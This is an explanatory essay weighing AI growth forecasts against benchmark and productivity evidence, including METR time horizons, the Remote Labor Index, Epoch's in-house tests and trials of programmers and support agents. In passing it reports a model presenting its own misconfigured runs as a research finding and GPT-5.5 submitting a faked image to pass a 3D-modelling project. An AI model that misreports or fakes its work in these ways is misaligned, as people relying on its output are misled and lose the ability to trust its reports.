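# Whether AI Capability Gains and Productivity Evidence Justify Forecasts of Rapid Economic and Scientific Transformation

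## What the forecasts claim and what they assume

Economists, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and AI companies publish widely differing forecasts of how much AI will add to economic output and scientific discovery, and how soon. Some economists expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% in total over a decade, while some people who build AI systems expect a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, possibly within a few years. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, AI models have improved fast at programming, mathematics, writing and much else that people do at a computer. The dispute is over how much these improvements will affect the wider economy and scientific research, and when.

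### Terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A baker who made 20 loaves an hour last year and makes 22 this year is 10% more productive. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in output left over after accounting for growth in labour and capital (machines, buildings and software). If the bakery made the two extra loaves by buying a bigger oven, economists attribute the gain to capital. If it made them with the same oven and hours by scheduling the dough better, they count the gain as TFP. The effects of new technology tend to appear in TFP, so several forecasters use it to state their estimates.

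A capability is what a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A model that can pass a law exam has that capability even if no law firm has bought the model. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human direction. For example, an agent given a bug report can read the code, change it, run the tests and submit the fix.

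A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through organisations, both in number of users and in depth of use. The two can increase decades apart. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, give the example of the electrified factory. Early owners kept the layout of the water mill, in which similar machines had to stand side by side along one long rotating shaft that drove them all. In the 1910s, small motors gave each machine its own power, so owners could rearrange the floor into an assembly line. The productivity gains then arrived, about thirty years after the invention.

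### Three sizes of forecast

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add little to growth. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, he adds up the savings on the tasks that AI can affect and estimates that it will raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He thinks even this estimate could be too high. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the corresponding gain in GDP at 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade. US GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, and productivity by about 2%, so an addition as small as Acemoglu's would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the statistics.

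Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect growth closer to the booms that came with electricity and information technology. By their figures, labour productivity in Europe grew 1.8% a year from 1899 to 1913, 3.1% from 1921 to 1932 as electricity spread, and 1.4% afterwards. In the United States, it grew 1.4% a year before the digital wave of 1996 to 2007, 2.2% during it and 1.0% after. If AI matches one of those waves, annual productivity growth would be 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points higher for a decade. When Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula with different inputs, they get an increase of 0.68 points, ten times his estimate. In either case, the extra growth stops once the whole economy has adopted the technology.

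The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, described a "productivity J-curve", in which a productivity boom can be under way before anyone can measure it. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend heavily on reorganising their work. Statisticians do not count much of that spending as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND survey drafted largely by language models and checked by the human researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues treat the J-curve as one reading of today's weak aggregate figures, but add that slow adoption alone would explain them equally well.

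Rapid transformation means growth in output or discovery at several times its historical rate, within years. The most detailed public version of this forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over the research that produces better AI (a research feedback loop), and capabilities climb steeply. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, appears in the scenario inside a research lab, in relative isolation from the rest of the world. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has described a similar loop and calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to Sarma and colleagues, Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and in January 2026 predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several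 fields within one to two years. These are mainly forecasts of capability, and it takes further argument to get from them to economic consequences.

Economists supply part of that argument in models of explosive growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treat AI as the latest form of an automation that began more than 200 years ago, and ask whether it could lead to a "singularity", in which growth keeps accelerating. New ideas raise output, but people produce the ideas, and the supply of researchers grows slowly. If machines can do the research, higher output pays for more machine researchers, whose ideas raise output again, and the growth rate climbs. Aghion has contributed to two of the three kinds of forecast, but they don't contradict each other, because the boom estimate covers AI in the production of goods and services and leaves out AI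 in the production of ideas. Aghion and Bunel think AI that produces ideas could raise growth permanently, though they say the size of the effect is difficult to quantify.

Some economists offer a range of scenarios instead of a single forecast. Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors wrote a set for Anthropic in 2026, with US growth of 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one, and 15.4% in the extreme one, which also has unemployment at 12%. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) compares the substantial scenario with the late 1990s, when broadband helped to take US growth to around 5%, and the extreme one with the quarter-century in which China industrialised. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares these scenarios with the estimates of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel. All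 three teams use similar formulas, but their results differ because they use different inputs.

### What the growth rates add up to

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate lead to large differences in output over time. At a rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The table applies this formula to several rates, assuming each stays constant.

| Growth a year | What it corresponds to | Years to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
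|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US productivity growth since 1947 | 35 | 122 |
| 2.7% | The same, plus 0.68 points from Aghion and Bunel | 26 | 131 |
| 4% | Twice the US productivity record | 18 | 148 |
| 15.4% | The extreme scenario written for Anthropic | 5 | 419 |
| 30% | Ten times US GDP growth since 1947 | 2.6 | 1,379 |

The last row fairly represents what some forecasters claim. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often define "transformative AI" as AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold. They also quote the researcher Paul Christiano, who defines even a *slow* takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

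Acemoglu's estimate would change the first row from 35 years to about 34. His disagreement with Aghion matters a great deal to a finance ministry, but both forecast growth within the range seen in the twentieth century. Evidence that settled the disagreement, such as a clear extra percentage point of productivity growth in the United States, would establish a boom but leave 30% growth nearly as speculative as before.

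### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" is misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades.

Their reason is that change happens in stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, companies build products on it, people and firms adopt the products, and finally organisations, laws and norms adapt. Narayanan illustrates the sequence in a slide talk of the same title: the language model comes first, then the AI code editor, then individuals making simple apps for themselves, and finally software fitted to each person. Faster progress in the early stages does not by itself speed up the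 later ones. In September 2025 the pair restated the point in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, for readers who had taken a disappointing model release as support for the thesis. They wrote that impacts will be slow even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so the quality of a new model should not change anyone's mind about the thesis. They cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

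People who expect rapid transformation reply that past technologies could not help with their own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI might learn a firm's habits on the job, redesign the workflow and remove the obstacles that slowed the adoption of electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles are outside the technology, in regulation and the difficulty of getting many parties to change together, so a better model would be of limited help. Evidence from present systems cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about how AI much more capable than today's would handle those obstacles.

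The thesis also has a stated exception. In 2025 the two authors said that their view did not depend on whether AI would improve its own design, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it did. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) states the condition more prominently, writing that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. He still doubts that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

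### The inferences behind a fast forecast

To get from today's AI models to rapid transformation, a forecaster has to accept five things.

1. Test scores reflect real work. A model that solves set programming problems can also do the programming that employers pay for, with its vague instructions and old code.
2. Faster tasks yield more output. If a lawyer drafts a contract in half the time, more contracts get signed, and the time does not simply vanish into review or into waiting for the client. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the parts of a workflow AI takes on are often not the parts that hold it up.
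3. Use spreads quickly, in depth as well as in number of users. A hundred million people can open a chatbot in two months without one company reorganising around it.
4. The gains are large in aggregate. The tasks that AI improves must make up a big share of the economy, and the tasks it leaves alone must not become the new limit on output.
5. AI research and science speed up in turn, so that the gains feed further gains instead of levelling off as they did after electricity.

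Acemoglu's forecast requires only modest versions of the first four, and the boom forecasts require stronger ones. Lasting growth of 30% a year requires all five.

Doubt about one step lowers confidence in the whole forecast but seldom refutes it. Suppose a reader gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then about 33%. If a new study leads the reader to lower one step to 40%, the total falls by half, to about 16%, but a prudent government would still plan for that possibility. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows that a forecast can be unlikely even when every step is plausible.

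The steps can also come in a different order. In *AI 2027*, the feedback loop starts inside an AI company before most firms have changed anything, and the far stronger systems that result then reach the wider economy. Slow adoption in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against that scenario than against a forecast that existing tools will gradually raise office productivity. Evidence that AI does little to speed up AI research would count directly against the *AI 2027* scenario.

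Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people forecasting different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 could both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The equivalent date for the full automation of labour, which also depends on somebody deploying the machines, was 2116. The wording of the questions may explain some of this 69-year gap, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how firms adopt technology.

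Economic transformation and scientific transformation can also happen without each other. A proof in pure mathematics adds nothing measurable to GDP in the year it appears, and a new drug molecule earns nothing until the trials are over. AI could also produce a boom by making call centres and accounting much cheaper, while research continued at its old pace. Scientific gains could vary by field too. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports scenarios by Alex Imas and co-authors in which AI takes over the nonphysical part of research. Output doubles in some fields and rises fifteenfold in computer science and statistics. Much of this variation is possible because some fields need more physical work than others. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, as Aghion and Bunel observe, but somebody still has to test them by experiment.

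## Reading a capability score as evidence about real work

Forecasts of rapid transformation assume that test scores reflect real work. Most of those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed method of marking. If a company announces that its model translates 60% of contracts correctly, a careful reader would ask whether it counted whole contracts or single sentences, and whether the human baseline was a professional translator, a student or nobody. The reader would also ask who chose the contracts, since short and tidy ones are easier. The grading method also affects the score, because a program that compares wording will pass different translations than a lawyer would. And the company may have given the model a favourable set-up, such as a glossary, several attempts or a large budget.

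These questions apply to every capability score, and the answers vary a lot among the four measures that follow.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known chart of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the team behind *AI 2027* considers it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, and that many people who share the chart take it to mean AI will soon replace much of the world's office staff.

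The chart plots each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR pays people with relevant skills to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures, on the assumption that success becomes less likely as the human time gets longer. If a task takes people a time *t*, the chance that the model completes it is

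*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, and the model itself may finish in minutes.

A 50% success rate is low for most jobs, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. If we set *b* to 1 for simplicity, the formula implies that a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, and 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

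*47* (AXRP, 2026), a January podcast interview with METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that by November models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is an increase from about five hours to forty, or three doublings, and Faisal puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

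METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis and allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which sometimes rest on a few attempts or, where nobody succeeded, on an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon reported as a 40-hour working week might be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that inflates every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect it. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

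A second problem is that equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model could therefore need much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains on the chart.

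*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of tasks that models fail. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that the tasks behind the original time horizons had mostly taken people 8 hours or less. If a model passes nearly all of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, and the fitted curve is a guess there. Longer tasks are hard to calibrate. Timing two people on each of fifty week-long tasks would take 4,000 hours of skilled work, and METR's new suite relies partly on estimates of how long people would need.

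The other reason is that long work tends to involve judgment, which is hard to grade. METR added some tasks of this kind, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, drawing on MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and poorly when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, told the magazine that he was not surprised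 by the shortfall on open-ended tasks.

So a time horizon of a working week is good evidence about a model's performance on self-contained software tasks with checkable results, but weak evidence about its performance over a week in an ordinary job.

### Paid projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Most came from people who sold the researchers samples of work they had already done. Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human graders compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

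In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% in November 2026, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Of the four measures, this one provides the best evidence that AI can now do whole pieces of paid work, because the standard is a client's acceptance and most of the projects are outside programming.

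The selection of projects still favours AI in some respects, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that needs contact with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's rank in search engines. But they also left out back-end programming, which AI does relatively well, because graders could not easily judge it on a web platform. The final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance marketplace Upwork.

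The automation rate also counts every project equally, regardless of price. The average project cost $633, three times the median, so a few expensive jobs account for much of the total value. An agent that passed only the cheap ones would earn far less than its automation rate suggests. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on results that the Center for AI Safety published in July, notes that success on the index did not fall as human time rose. That eases the concern about earnings somewhat, but it counts against using time horizons outside software, because they depend on longer tasks being harder.

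A freelance brief contains everything the worker needs, but an employee usually has to find out what the organisation already knows, how it likes things done and which result matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the criteria it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average in the October round.

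Hong and colleagues regard 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The criteria the models met were often the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, and a colleague who didn't check the settings could have believed it.

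*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, though the two have nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre.

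An index can hide differences of this size because it averages over a model's strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores of the previous pair, GPT-6 Astra (166) and Fable 5.1 (164). Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering, so an employer who bought Astra for software work because of its higher index would have chosen the weaker model for the job.

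The finding that no model met the standard on any task partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept in the test. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops the tasks that models pass, the number passed will stay at zero however good models become. The rise from 65% to 82% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is therefore more informative than the count of tasks passed, though it comes from a few tasks at one small research organisation.

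### How much the set-up matters

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of small interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles and leading AI models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, in a run that ARC Prize verified and that used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

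There is a reasonable case for using the adapter. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, observes that it preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. If OpenAI's products normally do that, a test with the adapter is closer to what customers get. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the earlier model, but OpenAI's launch chart set this result beside those of older models that had run under less favourable conditions. The choice of set-up can change which model ranks first. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard set-up, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapter.

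The higher score shows forecasters what engineers can get out of a model when they build around it, and firms can do some of that building too. The lower score is better for comparing models. Neither is direct evidence about employment, because solving these puzzles is not a job people are paid to do. The ARC Prize team has also warned that a perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

The test set-up also explains part of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. By then, 新智元 reports, the Center for AI Safety had added a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for correction until it is satisfied or the budget is spent. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the other models up to $50. A better model, a better procedure and a larger budget all contributed to the increase, and the published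 totals do not separate their effects. A buyer can use the same procedure but has to pay for it.

### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

The choice of tasks can mislead even when each test is sound. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) gathered 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and used a language model to match the tasks to a US government catalogue of 1,016 occupations. Two people checked a sample and agreed with the matching about 90% of the time.

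Computing and mathematical jobs dominate the benchmarks but make up 7.6% of US employment. The benchmarks underrepresent some mostly digital occupations as well as manual ones. By the same study's estimate, 88% of management tasks are digital, but management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples. The figures for law are 70% and 0.3%, and for architecture and engineering 71% and 0.7%. The benchmarks also concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and barely test dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job.

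Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since researchers prefer tasks that are easy to specify and check. Reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks, so the areas with the most tests are likely to progress fastest, and an average over existing benchmarks will tend to show more progress than an average over jobs would. Epoch AI detected an acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have accelerated as much.

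Whether the tests should match employment depends on the forecast. If the claim is that AI will soon do most jobs, the tests should look like most jobs. If it is that AI will transform the economy through a few fields, such as chip design and AI research, the tests can leave out estate agents with little loss. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) take the narrower approach in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They call it a mistake to choose subjects by their share of the economy, because the value of AI is very uneven and many tasks are already not worth the price of the best model. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law, where they expect the best models to matter most.

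### What a 41% success rate is worth

Suppose a buyer has a $200 project, the median price on the Remote Labor Index, and tries an AI agent first. The buyer checks the result, uses it if it is good, and otherwise hires the freelancer at full price. If *p* is the success rate, *a* the cost of running the agent and *c* the cost of checking, the average saving per project is

saving = 200 × *p* − *a* − *c*

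At a success rate of 41.3%, the first term is $82.60, so the agent is worth trying only if running and checking it cost less than that in total.

Suppose the run costs $20 and the buyer's time is worth $40 an hour. A logo that takes 15 minutes to judge costs $10 to check, and a building plan that takes two and a half hours costs $100. These costs are invented, but the first three success rates in the table are the index's best results in October 2025, July 2026 and November 2026.

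| Success rate | Average saving, $10 check | Average saving, $100 check |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | −$25 | −$115 |
| 16.1% | $2 | −$88 |
| 41.3% | $53 | −$37 |
| 80% | $130 | $40 |

When checking is cheap, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 15% and by November 2026 cuts the buyer's costs by a quarter. When checking is expensive, the same agent loses money until its success rate reaches 60%. Checking is relatively cheap for computer code that comes with good tests, and cheaper still for formal mathematical proofs, which a program can verify for almost nothing. It tends to be expensive for legal advice and medical research.

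This calculation leaves out several factors, some of which would raise the estimated savings and others lower them. A failed result may still give the freelancer a useful start, and if that cut the bill by $50, the loss with expensive checking would shrink from $37 to about $8. Buyers also learn what an agent is good at. An overall success rate of 41.3% could come from 75% on half of the project types and under 8% on the other half, and a buyer who used the agent only for the first half would save $30 a project even with the $100 check.

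However, the example assumes the buyer catches every failure. If one failure in five slips through, about 22% of the work the buyer accepts is bad. 新智元 describes a 3D-modelling project in which GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of the finished object, which a grader could discover only by opening the model file and inspecting the geometry. Buyers can't rely on another AI to do the checking either. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI graders on the index, the graders overstated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8's by a factor of about two and a half.

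### Level and speed

Data from inside AI companies support the view that scores overstate AI's usefulness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because benchmark tasks are more clearly defined than work inside a company. But a gap this large is hard to attribute to measurement error, and its direction agrees with what METR and Epoch AI found on open-ended tasks.

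The reply is that even a large gap in level means only a short delay when progress is exponential. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At 3.6 months each, performance on real work would trail benchmark performance by about a year and a half, which would push back the dates in a forecast of rapid transformation but not refute it. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would mean a lag of about four months.

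This holds only if real work improves at the same rate as the benchmark. Naam argues that real work improves more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the delay will lengthen every year. Four months of data from one company can't establish that trend, but the rate of improvement on real work is the right thing to track.

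The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for the other side here. Its projects are mostly in fields where a computer cannot grade the answer, and the best result rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, to 41 percent. Some of that increase came from better procedures and bigger budgets, and a rate of 41 percent cannot rise sixteenfold again. Even so, the gains clearly extend beyond coding and mathematics. They may matter less to an ordinary user. Fable 5.2's automation rate is about twice that of Opus 5.5, yet Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long work.

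The current level and the cost of checking therefore matter most for predicting this year's output. Over several years, a steady rate of improvement on real work would outweigh even a large error in today's level. The buyer whose check costs $100 would have had no reason to use any of these agents up to November 2026, despite a year of very fast progress, but would have a reason as soon as one passed 60%.

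## Measuring how much faster people work with AI

Most people who use AI at work give it parts of a job and do the rest themselves, unlike the buyer in that example, who hands over a whole project. A forecaster therefore also needs to know how much time AI saves them. The standard measure is the speed-up, the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a lawyer needs four hours to draft a contract alone and three hours with AI, the speed-up is 4/3, or about 1.33.

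Some researchers report such results as time saved and others as output per hour, and the two are easy to confuse. A 25% cut in the lawyer's time per contract raises contracts per hour by 33%. The gap widens as the effect grows, and an 80% cut in time means five times the output per hour. When a company advertises that its tool makes people "50% faster", it could mean that they produce 1.5 times as much per hour, or that they take half the time and so produce twice as much.

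### Ways to make the comparison

Researchers can't time the same programmer doing a task for the first time both with and without AI. To estimate how long the task would have taken without AI, they have to time another programmer, time a different task, or guess.

Many researchers give everyone the same task and randomly choose which people may use AI. Sida Peng and three co-authors, in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), recruited 95 programmers through Upwork and asked them to write a simple web server. The group with GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, took 56% less time. A shared task makes the results easy to compare, but it is usually artificial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out that the web server task is unlike most software work and probably resembles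 much of the model's training data. On a more complex task, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, measured a time saving of about 21% among 96 Google engineers, with a wide margin of error. People also differ a lot in skill, so these studies need many participants for the differences to average out.

Randomising tasks avoids the problem of differences in skill. Each worker lists real tasks they are about to do, and the investigator randomly allows or forbids AI for each one. The investigator then compares tasks done by the same person, so even a small group can give a usable estimate. But one person's tasks affect one another. A programmer who uses AI to learn how a piece of code works will be faster on the next task in that code, even with AI forbidden. Standard statistical methods assume that this doesn't happen. Recht (2025) objects in *Are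 developers finally out of a job* that a trial METR ran this way violates the assumption.

Researchers can also randomise which AI model each person uses. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, translators worked 12.3% faster. Researchers can use this design to measure how quickly the benefit grows as models improve, even among people who would refuse to give up AI. To measure how much time AI saves in total, they also need some participants to work without it, as in Merali's experiment.

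When a company introduces a tool in stages, researchers can compare the teams that have it with the teams still waiting. These staggered roll-outs cover ordinary work, often by thousands of people over many months, a scale few experiments could match. However, managers usually choose the order, and if they start with their most enthusiastic teams, the comparison will overstate how much the tool helps.

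Surveys are the cheapest method. They can include people who would never join a trial, and they can keep up with new models. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR advised readers to be sceptical of the size of these gains, and its own earlier trial gives good reason to be.

### Support agents and consultants

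Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reviews about twenty studies of particular tasks and jobs, up to March 2026. Most found gains. In one of the largest, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used the staggered roll-out of an AI assistant to study 5,172 customer-support agents at a big software company. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour, so each issue took about 13% less time.

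Novices gained most, at 30 to 35%, while the most skilled agents gained little and in some cases did slightly worse work. Imas attributes part of the benefit to the assistant retrieving patterns from past conversations. A new agent could therefore adopt habits that experienced colleagues had taken years to learn. Much of the gain would then be a one-time catch-up, and a company with mostly veteran staff should expect well under 15%.

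In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, agents with AI replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages, while customers wrote less. These changes continued into later stages of the chat, when the agents no longer had the assistant. Some of the time saved therefore came from a better start to the conversation, and timing only the replies AI helped write would miss that saving.

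In a 2023 study, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work with or without GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher. On a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it, apparently because they trusted wrong answers that the model stated confidently. Measuring only the consultants' speed would not have shown this loss of accuracy.

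A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, also in Imas's review, avoided the problem by measuring both workload and accuracy. The researchers randomised 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in the false-alarm rate. In most office jobs, it is harder to tell whether the work was right.

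Novices gain more from AI than experts in some studies and less in others. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,174 Argentine adults were given a business problem to solve, and AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants. The paper also cites research on more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. In a Kenyan trial with 640 small businesses, AI advice had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost. One possible reason is that a business owner has to judge which advice to follow, while a novice support agent can send a good reply that the AI suggests.

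For programmers, the measured effect of AI also depends on what researchers count. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three company trials covering nearly 5,000 developers and found that those with a coding assistant submitted 26% more pull requests (packages of changes for others to review). These developers also saved changes 14% more often and ran 38% more test builds, but a smaller share of their builds succeeded. Becker and colleagues argue that such counts can rise without any gain in productivity, for instance if AI leads developers to split the same work into smaller pieces.

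### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

To avoid that problem, Becker and colleagues at METR had developers define each task before randomly assigning whether they could use AI for it. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks averaged two hours each. When the developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

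Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, which means they worked at 0.84 times their speed without it. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have thought they took 48 minutes when they took about 71.

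The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they misjudged the effect of AI. The trial never required them to use AI, so a developer who could tell when it would cause a delay could have avoided most of the loss by working without it.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In the online discussion *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant described looking at social media while the AI worked and staying there long after it had finished. This happened mostly outside the trial, but it shows how people can lose time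 without noticing. Some developers also said the work took less effort with AI, which may be worthwhile even when the work takes longer.

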